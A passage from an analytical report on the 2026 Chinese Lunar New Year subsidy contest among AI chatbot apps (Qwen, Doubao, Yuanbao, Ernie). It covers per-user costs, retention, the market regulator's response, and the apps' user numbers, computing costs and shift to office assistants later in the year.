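| Peak, with Qwen's starting level corrected | 75 yuan | 30 yuan | 25 yuan |
| Peak, AICPB's figures | 167 to 250 yuan | 33 yuan | 20 yuan |
| February average compared with January | 153 yuan | 98 yuan | 70 yuan |

The second row includes a correction because Morgan Stanley seems to have used Qwen's weekly users as its starting number of daily users. AICPB gives only an upper limit of 10 million for that starting number, so its figures produce a range.

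Doubao is the cheapest in every row, but only because the calculation uses the minimum estimate of ByteDance's spending. On Morgan Stanley's peak figures, Yuanbao would have been cheaper if ByteDance had spent just over 1.8 billion yuan. The Gala partnership could easily have cost the extra 300 million. On the monthly averages, Yuanbao would have been cheaper only if ByteDance had spent more than about 2.1 billion.

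The peak calculation for Qwen also mixes money and users from different dates. QuestMobile put Qwen's peak on 7 February, the campaign's second day, when users had placed perhaps 36 million orders. At 25 yuan each, the vouchers used by then would have cost 900 million yuan, or about 14 yuan for each daily user added. Alibaba spent most of its money after the peak, partly on vouchers that people had already collected and partly on giving them a reason to keep coming back.

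The cost per user rises again if we count only users who were still there later. AICPB put Qwen at 22 million daily users on 21 February, 12 to 22 million more than before the campaign, so each additional user cost 227 to 417 yuan. Baidu paid about 146 yuan per additional daily user after its 2019 Gala campaign, measured over a longer period. Yuanbao's cost can't be calculated this way because it ended up with almost the same number of users as it started with. Each additional user would have cost 500 yuan if it kept 2 million of them, or 1,000 yuan if it kept 1 million.

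Shi and Guo found that the stand-alone Ernie app added only about 100,000 daily users, so Baidu spent about 5,000 yuan for each one. That very high figure leaves out Ernie's much larger audience inside the main Baidu app.

These per-user costs don't exclude people who would have come without the promotions, such as those who opened Doubao to try the video model Seedance 2.0. The true cost of each user the promotions brought in was therefore higher, probably for all three apps.

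Whether 153 yuan is too much to spend on a Qwen user depends on what that person does next. Alibaba would never recover the money from someone who came only for a free milk tea. If it earned 2 yuan from each later order, for example, a user would have to place about 77 orders to cover that, which would take about four months of buying lunch through Qwen every working day.

### How long people used the apps

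People spent less time per day in all three apps during the campaigns than before. The figures are QuestMobile's estimates, from Morgan Stanley's analysis. Yuanbao's starting level was calculated from its reported 32% fall.

| Minutes per user per day | Before | 2 to 8 February | 9 to 15 February | 16 to 22 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 10.2 | no figure | no figure | 8.7 |
| Yuanbao | about 9.6 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
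| Qwen | 6.3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

An average like this can fall even if nobody uses an app less. If 10 people use an assistant for 10 minutes a day and 10 newcomers join who use it for 2, the average drops from 10 minutes to 6. Qwen had few daily users before its campaign, so newcomers affected its average much more than they affected Doubao's.

Some of Doubao's apparent strength therefore comes from its size. It averaged 95.8 million daily users in February, according to Shi and Guo. If it had about 80 million a day until the cash draws opened on the 13th, it must have averaged about 108 million for the rest of the month. If the original 80 million kept using it for 10.2 minutes a day, the newcomers would have spent a little over 4 minutes. The same calculation gives a little over 2 minutes a day for Qwen's newcomers in the week of New Year's Eve. Doubao still does better, but the difference is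 smaller than their respective falls of 15% and 51% suggest.

Yuanbao's average time per user rose in the last week, as its giveaway ended and its number of daily users began to fall. The rise isn't necessarily a sign of success, because when people who came only for a prize stop opening an app, the remaining users are likely to be those who spend more time in it.

QuestMobile's estimate for Yuanbao's first week is about 30% below January's level, but Tencent reported a rise of over 80% since the campaign page opened. Tencent may have used a different comparison period or counted different users. It didn't publish the minutes behind its figure, so there is no way to check.

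Total time spent in Qwen is a better measure of its use than the average time per user. By QuestMobile's estimates, people spent about 45 million minutes a day in the app before the campaign (7 million users at 6.3 minutes each). The February average implies about 43 million daily users from the 8th to the end of the month, who would have spent 129 million minutes a day at 3 minutes each. Total use therefore nearly tripled, even though each person used the app for about half as long. If there were only 22 million daily users, as AICPB counted, the total would be 66 million minutes, hardly more than 10 million users, AICPB's upper limit for the period before the campaign, would have spent at the earlier average.

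How often people return is a fairer measure for an assistant built to take quick orders. Based on the ratio of daily to weekly users, Qwen's average weekly user opened it on nearly three days a week before the campaign and a little over two afterwards. Doubao's average stayed at about three days.

### Did the new users stay?

AICPB and Morgan Stanley both found that Qwen retained its users best and Yuanbao worst. Pan and Goh report that Qwen had 22 million users on 21 February, 8 million below AICPB's figure for its peak and the smallest drop of the three. That is 73% of its peak, but it includes people who were already using Qwen. Qwen kept between 60% and 73% of the users it had added, depending on its exact starting level.

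QuestMobile's data show many more people using Qwen after the peak than AICPB's do, but also a larger drop. QuestMobile's average of 43 million users after 7 February is nearly twice AICPB's figure for 21 February, but only 58% of QuestMobile's peak of 73.5 million. The two companies' percentages measure quite different things, because QuestMobile's compares an average with a peak on 7 February, while AICPB's compares a single day with a peak five days earlier.

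According to Morgan Stanley, Yuanbao lost almost all its gain. Shi and Guo's monthly average of 17.2 million is consistent with this, as it is less than half of QuestMobile's peak of 40.5 million. Yuanbao's weekly users peaked at 56 million in the week from 16 to 22 February, but that total includes people who opened the app only on New Year's Eve.

Neither tracker published retention in the strict sense, which would require following the same people over time. If a million people who came for tea stop using Qwen and a million others start, the daily count stays the same even though the app has kept none of the first group. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could measure retention from their own records, but none released the results for the holiday.

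The timing also favoured Qwen. Doubao's cash draws ended on 16 February and Yuanbao's main giveaway on the 17th, while people could still use Qwen's vouchers on the 21st. A fairer test would compare Yuanbao a few days after 17 February with Qwen a few days after 3 March. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because some second-round vouchers were valid until 30 April.

Wallstreetcn's second summary of the Morgan Stanley research treats the voucher extensions as a possible reason for Qwen's high numbers. The extensions gave people with unused vouchers eight more days to open the app. A user who had collected 21 vouchers could order a free drink every day for three weeks and look the same in the data as a habitual user.

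Most people who opened Qwen late in the holiday weren't buying anything that day. By Alibaba's count, users placed about 7 million orders a day from 12 to 23 February, which puts a rough upper limit on how many people were spending vouchers each day. Even if every order came from a different person, buyers made up only about a third of daily users on the 21st by AICPB's figure of 22 million, or about a sixth by QuestMobile's figure of 43 million.

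Some of them would still have opened the app because of the vouchers, to invite friends, check what they had left or look at offers. It is hard to separate people who came for the giveaway from those who didn't, even with QuestMobile's count of participants. QuestMobile estimated that only 19.7 million of Qwen's 73.5 million users on 7 February, or 27%, took part in the campaign. But the app had only 7 million users two days earlier, so tens of millions of the people counted as non-participants must also have come because of the giveaway.

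AICPB credited Qwen's retention to its "practical, everyday use cases", but its figures can't separate the usefulness of the service from the appeal of free groceries and tea. Later QuestMobile data, quoted by Sinolytics, are slightly more encouraging for Alibaba because they show Qwen's monthly users growing faster than any rival's between January and March.

### A different winner for each measure

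These are the rankings from the trackers and Morgan Stanley.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak daily users (QuestMobile) | Doubao | Qwen | Yuanbao |
| Peak daily users (AICPB) | Doubao | Yuanbao | Qwen |
| Daily users added, February average (QuestMobile) | Qwen | Doubao | Yuanbao |
| Minutes per user (QuestMobile) | Doubao | Yuanbao | Qwen |
| Users kept after the peak (AICPB and Morgan Stanley) | Qwen | Doubao | Yuanbao |

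Morgan Stanley considered Doubao's performance the most balanced and Qwen's orders the most impressive commercial result. It concluded that only these two could really keep users, and warned that subsidies alone could not give a company a lasting advantage.

That conclusion is better supported for Yuanbao's failure than for Qwen's success. Yuanbao's users left when Tencent stopped handing out cash, whereas Alibaba was still paying for Qwen's orders when the bank examined the data. Doubao's daily users were still above their early-February level after its draws ended, but many of them may have stayed to make videos with Seedance, which ByteDance would have released with or without the prizes.

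## Why did the market regulator step in, and did it change anything?

On Friday, 13 February 2026, a week after Alibaba's first vouchers and three days before the Gala, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) called in seven platform companies to warn them about their promotions. It announced the meeting the next day, so some accounts date it to the 14th. The seven were Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Douyin, JD.com, Meituan and Taobao Instant Commerce, the Alibaba delivery service that handled Qwen's orders. They included all four companies in the AI contest, since Douyin belongs to ByteDance.

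### Was the meeting about AI?

SAMR told the companies to comply strictly with the laws on unfair competition, pricing, consumer rights and e-commerce, according to the Xinhua report in Sarawak Tribune's *China’s market watchdog summons 7 platform companies over unfair competition* (2026). It also asked them to standardize their promotions and curb "all forms of disorderly competition". *China market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions* (Cheng, 2026) adds that SAMR wanted them to strengthen internal compliance. Neither account mentions AI, red packets, a deadline or a punishment.

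The international law firm CMS writes in its *China regulatory update* that the meeting "may have been related" to AI "red envelope" promotions, although the heading above that text describes the meeting as a summons over them.

The list of companies is better evidence. Bao (2026), in *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition*, counts this as the third official intervention on fair competition in a year. In May and July 2025, SAMR had summoned JD.com, Meituan and Ele.me, which has since become Taobao Instant Commerce. In February it added Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Douyin, names that belong to the four companies that were giving money away through AI assistants. It left out Pinduoduo, which would be strange if its main concern had been online shopping. When Beijing's city regulator summoned five platforms over shopping promotions in June, its list included Pinduoduo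 but not Baidu or Tencent (刘, 2026, *北京市市场监督管理局约谈5家电商平台*).

The AI giveaways were probably one of SAMR's concerns, though not necessarily the main one. On the same day, according to Bao, SAMR and two financial regulators summoned six travel platforms about their lending partnerships, which suggests a wider sweep before the holiday. SAMR was also willing to name AI when AI was the subject. On 6 February it had published five cases of unfair competition in the AI industry, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Five Typical Cases*. One case led to a fine of about 62,700 yuan for deceptive marketing of AI services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation issued CNY 62’692.7 fine*.

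### Involution, from food delivery to chatbots

Chinese officials call the kind of competition they want to stop "involution". Zhang and Song explain in ProMarket, a competition policy publication, that anthropologists and economists first used the word for a system that absorbs more and more effort without increasing its output. It became a Chinese buzzword in 2020. The Communist Party's Politburo called for an end to such competition in July 2024, according to Caixin's *Beijing Summons Tech Giants to Curb Cutthroat Competition* (2026).

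Food delivery was the main example among internet companies. JD.com entered the market in February 2025 with generous subsidies, and Zhang and Song report that JD.com, Meituan and Ele.me spent over 100 billion yuan in two quarters. In January 2026 the authorities opened an inquiry into the industry's "excessive subsidies" and price wars, according to Yicai Global (2026). By Morgan Stanley's estimate, the AI giveaways cost less than a tenth of what the three delivery companies spent.

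To see how involution could apply to chatbots, suppose four assistants have equal market shares and each company spends 1 billion yuan on red packets. If the shares are still equal afterwards, the public has received 4 billion yuan, but the companies have less money and the assistants are no better. Yuanbao's giveaway came close to this, since Yuanbao lost almost all the users it had gained. The contest as a whole fits this pattern less well, because the companies were also releasing new models in those weeks and some of the people they attracted may never have used AI before.

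Alibaba's campaign was the closest to what SAMR was already investigating, because a Qwen voucher was in effect a food-delivery subsidy that people had to claim through a chatbot. The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, bans platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost. Zhang and Song read the ban as covering any below-cost price that a platform dictates, even if the merchant is subsidized, and think lawmakers regard heavy subsidies as a form of compulsion. On that reading, Alibaba could have been at risk even if it paid for every voucher itself.

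### What the platform guidelines cover

SAMR also issued non-binding antitrust guidelines for internet platforms on 13 February. Caixin's *China Takes Aim at Online Platforms’ Monopolistic Practices* (2026) lists algorithmic collusion, forced exclusivity and selling below cost among the guidelines' eight high-risk behaviours. The AI giveaways can't have prompted the guidelines, because SAMR had published a draft in November 2025, as Cheng's *SAMR unveils draft antitrust guideline for internet firms* (2025) reported.

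The guidelines' section on selling below cost is the most relevant to a free chatbot. Every answer costs money to compute, so a free assistant without advertising is always priced below cost, and a 25-yuan voucher pushes the price below zero. But under the guidelines, a company is at risk only if it has a dominant market position, has no valid reason for the low price, and excludes or restricts competition. SAMR would look at whether the company was using the price to drive out rivals and could profit unfairly once they had gone. Its example is a dominant platform that gives merchants free entry and large subsidies for an unreasonably long time, then raises its fees after competitors leave.

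That case would be hard to make against any of the four companies. Doubao had the most users, and SAMR counts active users, time spent and the owner's wealth as signs of dominance. But it also considers how easily people can switch services or use several at once, and chatbot users can do both. All four companies were also large, and none was likely to leave the market because of one holiday's giveaways.

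The companies could also have defended their giveaways as promotions or new product launches. SAMR accepts both as valid reasons for selling below cost if they last a reasonable time, though it doesn't define "reasonable". Tencent's giveaway ran for 17 days and Baidu's for 46. Matching a competitor generally isn't a valid reason, so Tencent could not have justified its red packets by pointing to Alibaba's vouchers.

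WeChat's blocks on links to Qwen and Ernie are a more plausible antitrust problem, because it is easier to argue that WeChat is dominant. The guidelines warn dominant platforms against restricting links without a valid reason. SAMR accepts fair and non-discriminatory platform rules as a valid reason, so Tencent could answer that it applied the same rule to its own assistant.

SAMR did not need to prove any of this to call the companies in. It named four laws at the meeting, but not the Anti-Monopoly Law, on which the guidelines are based. *A Look Back at the Year of the Snake* (2026), by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that the revised unfair-competition law can apply to companies that aren't dominant. It also describes talks like this one as "soft" enforcement that can set the standard companies follow.

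### Reasons to leave the subsidies alone

Other parts of the government had reasons to like the giveaways. The "AI Plus" plan called for much wider use of AI, and the companies were paying to spread it among older people and in smaller cities. The vouchers also seemed to help consumer spending, which TRT World's *AI driving New Year consumer demand in China* credits partly to AI promotions. But the order totals can't show how much of the spending was new, because customers who got a free milk tea might have bought one anyway.

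Zhang and Song argue that the campaign against involution itself threatens competition. In food delivery, subsidies benefited customers, riders and restaurants, and JD.com had 19% of the market by the end of 2025, less than a year after it entered. Officials who discourage price cuts may protect the companies that are already ahead and make it easier for them to collude.

That argument applies quite well to the AI contest, where Doubao was ahead and Qwen was only three months old under that name. QuestMobile estimates that Qwen added more daily users than Doubao between January and February. If SAMR had banned giveaways at the end of January, it would have removed Alibaba's quickest way of challenging ByteDance.

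Zhang and Song write that Beijing hopes companies will spend less on price wars and put the savings into innovation, but they doubt the savings will go there. Tencent's red packets, at least, probably didn't crowd out research, since they were a small part of its AI spending.

### Were smaller AI companies harmed?

A start-up can't give away 3 billion yuan, so the companies with the most reason to complain were independents such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the assistant Kimi. They could have lost users to rivals that offered free tea, even if those rivals' assistants were no better. Investors might also have become less willing to fund a chatbot that had to compete with Tencent's and Alibaba's spending.

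There is no good evidence that either happened. Michigan Public's report on the contest mentions both start-ups but gives no figures for losses, and it quotes a view that the renewed competition is good for innovation. AICPB's holiday survey covered only Doubao, Yuanbao and Qwen, so it can't show whether people stopped using Kimi. A gain for Qwen also doesn't necessarily mean a loss for another assistant, since a person can order tea through Qwen and still use DeepSeek for homework.

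DeepSeek's position is also unusual because Tencent's Yuanbao app offers DeepSeek's models, so some of the people Tencent paid to attract were using a rival's technology. Measuring harm would require daily user counts for the start-ups from January to April and a way to separate the effect of the giveaways from that of the new models released at the same time.

### What the companies did next

The meeting didn't stop the giveaways. ByteDance held its prize draws at the Gala three days later, and Baidu's campaign ran until 12 March as planned. On 17 February, Alibaba said it would extend Qwen's promotions again. The companies evidently didn't take the warning as an order to stop, though they may have dropped or scaled down unannounced offers.

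A few weeks after SAMR met with food-delivery companies in July 2025, Meituan, Taobao, Ele.me and JD.com publicly promised to plan their subsidies better and avoid selling far below cost (Cheng, 2025, *Platforms to rein in aggressive discounting*). There is no sign of a similar pledge about AI assistants. Even the 2025 promises had limited effect, since the authorities were investigating delivery subsidies again by January 2026.

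Officials kept acting against internet companies throughout 2026, but for other reasons. The table draws on CMS, 刘, ChinaTravelNews' *Beijing summons 12 platforms over unfair competition, abusive rules, and false advertising* (2026), TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026) and SAMR's notice from November.

| Date | Who acted | Companies or apps | Subject |
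|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Beijing city authorities | 12 travel, delivery, shopping and video platforms | merchants' control over prices, unfair platform rules, false advertising |
| 17 April | SAMR | seven e-commerce platforms | fines of 3.6 billion yuan over food safety |
| 28 April | Cyberspace Administration of China | CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina | missing labels on AI-generated content |
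| 11 June | Beijing city regulator | Taobao and Tmall, JD.com, Pinduoduo, Douyin, Xiaohongshu | promotions for the "618" shopping festival |
| November | SAMR | major platforms | guidance before the Double 11 shopping festival |

No known penalty concerned the AI giveaways. The only AI apps in the table were there because of problems with labels. The two Beijing meetings were part of a city campaign that began in October 2025 with a list of 49 prohibited behaviours, according to Caixin's *Beijing Summons E-Commerce Giants Over Excessive Competition* (2026), so the AI contest didn't prompt them either.

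The June findings would still have been awkward for the AI companies if officials had applied the same standards to them. *北京市市场监督管理局约谈5家电商平台* (沈 and 吴, 2026) reports that Taobao advertised a "10 billion yuan subsidy" for the festival but repeatedly refused to tell the regulator how much it was really spending or how it split the cost with merchants. Alibaba's account of its Qwen vouchers also omits both the actual spending and the split with merchants. The regulator also criticized Xiaohongshu for running a prize draw without publishing the odds. The odds also mattered in the large draws Tencent and ByteDance ran in February, since most of Doubao's winners got only a few yuan.

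### Binding rules from April

The government's most important later step was to issue binding rules on platform pricing, which took effect on 10 April. The rules ban selling below cost to exclude competitors and restrict platforms from demanding the lowest price on the internet, according to Gibson Dunn's *Antitrust in China* (2026). They came too late for the giveaways, apart from some Qwen vouchers valid until the end of April, but they would cover a repeat at the 2027 festival. Regulators would still have to show that a company was trying to exclude its rivals, which would be difficult in the case of a two-week tea giveaway.

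Shopping promotions did change after the rules came in. 证券时报's *淡化流量执念 “双11”平台商家跳出低价内卷* (2026) reported that the big platforms talked less about the lowest price and total sales at November's Double 11 festival, and that JD.com and Douyin held shorter sales than the year before. A bicycle seller interviewed credited official policy, but also thought the platforms had realized that merchants need to make a profit. One analyst gave a purely commercial reason, that platforms can no longer grow just by attracting more visitors. AI assistants were still looking for new users, so their owners had less commercial reason to stop paying to attract them.

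## What became of the assistants between March and December 2026?

By the autumn of 2026, Tencent had become much less willing to pay for new chatbot users, though no regulator had told it to stop. TechNode's *Tencent cuts Yuanbao spending after AI app falls short of expectations* (2026) reported that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November that the company had substantially reduced spending on Yuanbao. Doubao had more daily users by then than on New Year's Eve, but cost ByteDance far more to run than it earned. All four companies were also promoting AI assistants for office work, and ByteDance and Tencent had begun to earn substantial revenue from theirs.

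### User numbers after the holiday

*China's AI app market* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Doubao had about twice as many monthly users in March as the second-largest app. The trackers QuestMobile and Xsignal cover the following months. Xsignal, a data firm that compiles a ranking with the Beijing News, counts Doubao's app and website together, so its totals are higher than QuestMobile's.

The QuestMobile figures in this table come from *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (凤凰网, 2026) and *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (杨, 2026). The Xsignal figures come from *AI App半年考* and *AI App月报* (both 杜 and 罗, 2026).

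| Monthly users (millions) | January | February | June | July | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao (QuestMobile) | – | – | 382 | – | 419 |
| Qwen (QuestMobile) | – | – | 167 | – | 158 |
| DeepSeek (QuestMobile) | – | – | 130 | – | 123 |
| Doubao (Xsignal) | about 330 (implied) | – | 528 | 529 | – |
| Qwen (Xsignal) | 72 | 322 | over 200 | 177 | – |
| Yuanbao (Xsignal) | – | about 130 (implied) | 79 | – | – |
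| DeepSeek (Xsignal) | – | – | 165 | 139 | – |

QuestMobile also estimated that Doubao had 181 million daily users on 30 September and Qwen had 29 million. Doubao's figure was 25% above its New Year's Eve peak of 144.5 million. LatePost, a Chinese business news outlet, had already put Doubao's daily users above 200 million in the first half of the year. The gap is unsurprising, since QuestMobile's estimates have tended to be lower than other counts of the same apps.

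Qwen's 29 million daily users are about four times the number it had on the day before Alibaba's vouchers, but only 40% of its February peak. Qwen kept about a third of the daily users it had added by that peak, though nobody has published how many of them were the same people.

If 30 September was a typical day, the average Doubao user opened the app on about 13 days that month, and the average Qwen user on between five and six. QuestMobile's estimate of 132.5 minutes a month for Doubao then works out to about 10 minutes per day of use, the same as before the holiday. So the drop in February seems to have been temporary.

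Between June and September, the average Doubao user used the app 6.1% fewer times and spent 7.8% less time in it, according to 李 (2026), *AI入口大战，QuestMobile：豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次、时长第一*. But Doubao had more users by September, so the total time spent in it rose by about 1%. QuestMobile attributes a similar dip across AI apps to the retreat of "agents", which probably means the user-made characters that Doubao and Qwen removed in July.

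Yuanbao fell below 100 million monthly users. Xsignal counted 79 million in June, nearly 40% fewer than in February. 蓝鲸新闻 reported 37.33 million for September, but that figure may come from a different count, so the two numbers don't prove that Yuanbao's user base halved over the summer. 钛媒体's *元宝退？WorkBuddy进* says that monthly users were still growing in the third quarter, though the sentence may refer only to Yuanbao's search feature. People who stayed used Yuanbao fairly often, at 38.7 times a month, compared with 72 for Doubao and fewer than 20 for Qwen and Ernie.

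The figures for Ernie are the least precise. 杜 and 罗 put it at between 10 million and 100 million monthly users in June. Use of the search business around it was also falling. QuestMobile found that people opened search apps 21.7% less often than in August 2025 and spent 17.2% less time in them.

### Why a popular chatbot loses money

Doubao earned less than 1 million yuan a day in the first half of 2026, mostly from shopping commissions, while its computing cost tens of millions a day. The Hong Kong Economic Journal attributed both figures to LatePost. With 200 million daily users, Doubao earned an average of less than 0.005 yuan per user per day. If "tens of millions" means 20 to 90 million yuan, computing cost 0.10 to 0.45 yuan per user per day, at least 20 times the revenue.

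LatePost reported that Seedance brings in about $2 billion a year, nearly enough to cover Doubao's computing. That is roughly 37 million yuan a day, so Doubao's computing probably cost a little more, or about 0.2 yuan per user a day. At that rate, running Doubao for about seven months would cost ByteDance 8 billion yuan, as much as Morgan Stanley estimated all four companies had spent on the New Year contest.

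LatePost estimated the cost by taking the prices that Volcano Engine charges outside developers, removing the profit margin and applying the result to people's usage habits. ByteDance's real cost could be lower if, for example, it runs Doubao on spare computers at quiet times. But the cost would have to be at least 95% below 20 million yuan to match revenue.

LatePost estimates that 15 to 20 minutes of typed chat costs only a few fen, while reasoning, image recognition, voice calls and video calls cost several times to tens of times as much, mainly because the model has to process more tokens. If a typed question takes 50 tokens and a photograph takes 1,000, the photograph adds 20 times as much input as the question. A video call that sends one such picture a second would add 60,000 tokens of input a minute. Voice calls also require the system to process sound and generate speech. With reasoning,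 the model may write thousands of tokens of working to produce a two-line answer.

Even a text-only Doubao would lose money. Serving 200 million people at 3 fen each would cost 6 million yuan a day, at least six times what the app earned.

Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* contrasts AI assistants with older internet businesses, which could afford to spend money attracting users because serving one more person cost almost nothing. The users ByteDance attracted with prizes in February kept costing it money as long as they used Doubao.

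Shopping sales through Doubao were about 10 million yuan a day, and ByteDance's commission was under 10%. Even at 10%, sales would have to reach around 370 million yuan a day to cover the cost of computing. The gateway argument assumed that sales through an assistant could become large, but in June they were still tiny for an app with 200 million daily users.

### Did people buy the paid version?

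Zhu reported in May that ByteDance was preparing subscriptions for Doubao, and in June LatePost said the paid version was still in preparation. By the time QuestMobile published its third-quarter report in October, both Doubao and Qwen had paid tiers. QuestMobile said their user numbers had been steady since the launch and took this as proof that free and paid versions could coexist.

That is good evidence that charging for extra features didn't drive people away from the free app, but it doesn't show that anyone paid. Neither QuestMobile nor the companies reported how many people subscribed, and free users would have had little reason to leave if the free version stayed much the same.

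At 37 million yuan a day, computing costs ByteDance about 1.1 billion yuan a month. At a hypothetical price of 50 yuan a month, roughly 22 million people, or 11% of daily users, would have to subscribe to cover that. The real number would be higher, because subscribers are likely to use the features that cost the most to run.

杜 and 罗 report that Moonshot AI stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions to Kimi on 19 July because demand for its new K3 model had exceeded its computing capacity and it wanted to protect existing subscribers. By then some people in China were paying for chatbots, at least for a model they considered unusually good, although an analyst had said at the start of the year that nobody was.

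### The move to the office

According to LatePost, ByteDance began shifting its AI resources from Doubao to business products after its executives visited the American company Anthropic. The Seedance model gave ByteDance a commercial reason for the shift, since businesses provided most of the model's revenue, about 70% of which remained after server costs. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* that by late July ByteDance was making about $4 billion a year from AI, the most any Chinese company had publicly claimed.

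The same article describes a reorganisation of Lark, ByteDance's app for workplace messages and documents, known in China as Feishu. Lark's product team joined the group that runs Doubao, under Doubao's head, Zhao Qi. Its sales and support staff moved to Volcano Engine. On 25 August, ByteDance launched Doubao Work, an assistant that connects to Lark, breaks a job into steps and can operate a computer with the user's permission.

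In September, ByteDance cut the team of about 50 people responsible for Doubao's chat strategy and evaluation by roughly half, according to a LatePost report summarised in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026). Some team members moved to Lark or to Doubao's monetisation team. TechNode's *ByteDance opens invitation-only beta for Xiaodou personal AI assistant* (2026) reported that in late November the company opened an invitation-only test of Xiaodou, a personal assistant that can offer help before the user asks, and that it planned to move Xiaodou's features into Doubao gradually.

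Tencent released its office assistant, WorkBuddy, in March. By early November it had more than 10 million daily users and Doubao Work had more than 8 million, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge*. Alibaba combined three products into Qwen Office, and Baidu has an assistant called Dazi. QuestMobile's monthly figures for September were 32.4 million for WorkBuddy, 9.8 million for Dazi and 7.9 million for Qwen Office.

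These products have far fewer users than Doubao but earn much more from each one. Tencent put WorkBuddy's annualised revenue at over $500 million, or about 0.9 yuan a day per daily user. ByteDance said Doubao Work's annual recurring revenue from businesses had passed 2 billion yuan, or about 0.7 yuan a day per daily user. Both per-user figures are more than 100 times what Doubao earned.

Tencent calculated WorkBuddy's annual revenue figure by scaling up seven days of sales in November. 卫夕指北 points out that those days were close to both the release of Tencent's Hy4 model and the end of a free offer on 15 November, so sales may have been unusually high. The figure is also gross revenue. WorkBuddy runs many models from other companies, and Tencent hasn't said how much it pays them.

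WorkBuddy's 10 million users also consume more than 100 trillion tokens a day, or about 10 million each. Dividing the annualised revenue by a year's use at that rate gives about 0.09 yuan per million tokens, so Tencent must be giving much of the use away or selling it very cheaply. Lau said one heavy user paid as much as 40,000 yuan a month for tokens. 钛媒体 notes that Tencent has not published how many customers pay, how many renew, or what it costs to serve them.

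It is unclear how much of ByteDance's 2 billion yuan figure is new money, because Doubao Work grew out of Lark, which already had business customers. Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at the business AI company AInnovation, told Yicai that Chinese companies still aren't fully in the habit of paying for software subscriptions.

### What AI spending did to profits

Tencent's accounts are the clearest because they show how much its newer AI products reduced its operating profit each quarter. During the year, Tencent added Xiaowei, the assistant inside WeChat, to this group of products. The figures below come from Tencent's results announcement, 卫夕指北 and 钛媒体, and use Tencent's adjusted operating profit.

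| Quarter of 2026 | Operating profit (yuan) | Reduction from new AI products (yuan) | Growth in marketing costs from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75.6 billion | 8.8 billion | 44% |
| Second | 75.6 billion | 10.5 billion | 26% |
| Third | 68.1 billion | 15.2 billion | 6% |

In the third quarter, operating profit fell 6% from a year earlier, but it would have risen 8% without the new AI products. Over nine months, these products reduced profit by 34.5 billion yuan, more than 30 times the cost of Yuanbao's red packets.

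Most of this money went into research. Tencent's research spending rose 42% in the third quarter, to 32.4 billion yuan. The new products reduced its gross profit by only about 2 billion yuan, a figure that includes the direct cost of running them but not research or marketing. Doubao's main concern, by contrast, was the cost of answering free users.

Tencent has also found a cheaper way to offer a free assistant. Lau said that Xiaowei would cost less per quarter than Yuanbao did early in the year, even if all 1.4 billion WeChat users had it. Xiaowei uses a small model, and Lau admitted that it was deliberately less capable than Meta's Muse agent. He expects it to catch up in 12 to 18 months as computing gets cheaper.

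Spending on data centres will affect profits for longer. Tencent's capital spending reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than six times what it was a year earlier. Its free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan, mostly because it paid for computing power in advance. Without those prepayments, it would have been plus 16.9 billion. Alibaba's capital spending rose 75% to 67.7 billion yuan in the second quarter, mainly for AI. Companies spread the cost of such equipment over several years, so much of it has not yet reduced their reported profits. ByteDance, which is not listed, publishes no comparable accounts.

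### How much of this began with the holiday?

Zhu credits the New Year promotions for much of Doubao's lead. But Doubao was already China's most used AI app in 2025 and would probably have kept growing in 2026 without the Gala.

The trackers' figures suggest different timing for Doubao's growth. By Xsignal's count, Doubao rose from about 330 million monthly users in January to around 500 million in March and then hardly grew. The Gala could explain that rise, but Seedance and Doubao 2.0 could explain it equally well. QuestMobile's data suggest that Doubao had about 80 million daily users in early February, perhaps 108 million later that month and 181 million by the end of September. On those numbers, nearly three-quarters of the increase came after the holiday. Both trackers could be right if many people started using Doubao occasionally in February and later opened the app more often.

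Other apps offer a rough comparison. Yuanbao shrank after running a large giveaway, so red packets were clearly not enough to sustain growth. DeepSeek took little part in the promotions and ended September with slightly fewer users than in June, so the general popularity of AI wasn't enough either. Kimi gained 16 million monthly users in July, a rise of 62%, after releasing K3, which is the best evidence here that a new model can attract many people without a giveaway or a television show.

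The case for a lasting holiday effect is strongest for Qwen. Its monthly users more than quadrupled in February, and in July it still had about two and a half times as many as in January. Some of those users must have discovered it through the vouchers. But Alibaba was also adding Qwen to cars, phones and earphones, and the app grew again in June, after the last vouchers had expired.

The disappointing giveaways are unlikely to have been the main cause of the move to office assistants. Tencent launched WorkBuddy in March, so it must have started work on it before it could know how many Yuanbao users would stay. 杜 and 罗 point instead to the fast-growing revenue of Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, around the time of the holiday. Yicai Global comes close to blaming the giveaways, writing that the holiday traffic "faded almost as quickly as it arrived", but this is wrong for Doubao.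 Yuanbao's decline probably made it easier for Tencent to move money away from consumer chatbots, but Doubao's success put much the same pressure on ByteDance, since more users meant higher costs.

### Will the companies do it again in 2027?

Du and Luo think February's contest may have been the last time Chinese AI apps fought for users with subsidies on that scale. QuestMobile similarly said in its autumn report that the "entrance war" was nearly over and that companies were now competing to get existing users to do more.

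By early December there was no sign of a giveaway for the next Lunar New Year, on 6 February 2027. This is weak evidence that there won't be one, because last time ByteDance's Gala partnership became public only on 28 December, and the giveaway announcements came weeks later. Tencent is unlikely to spend another billion yuan on Yuanbao after cutting its budget, but it could still use red packets to introduce people to Xiaowei, which they wouldn't have to download. ByteDance has less reason to pay to attract free users while it loses money on each one, unless it thinks the Gala could lead some of them to subscribe.
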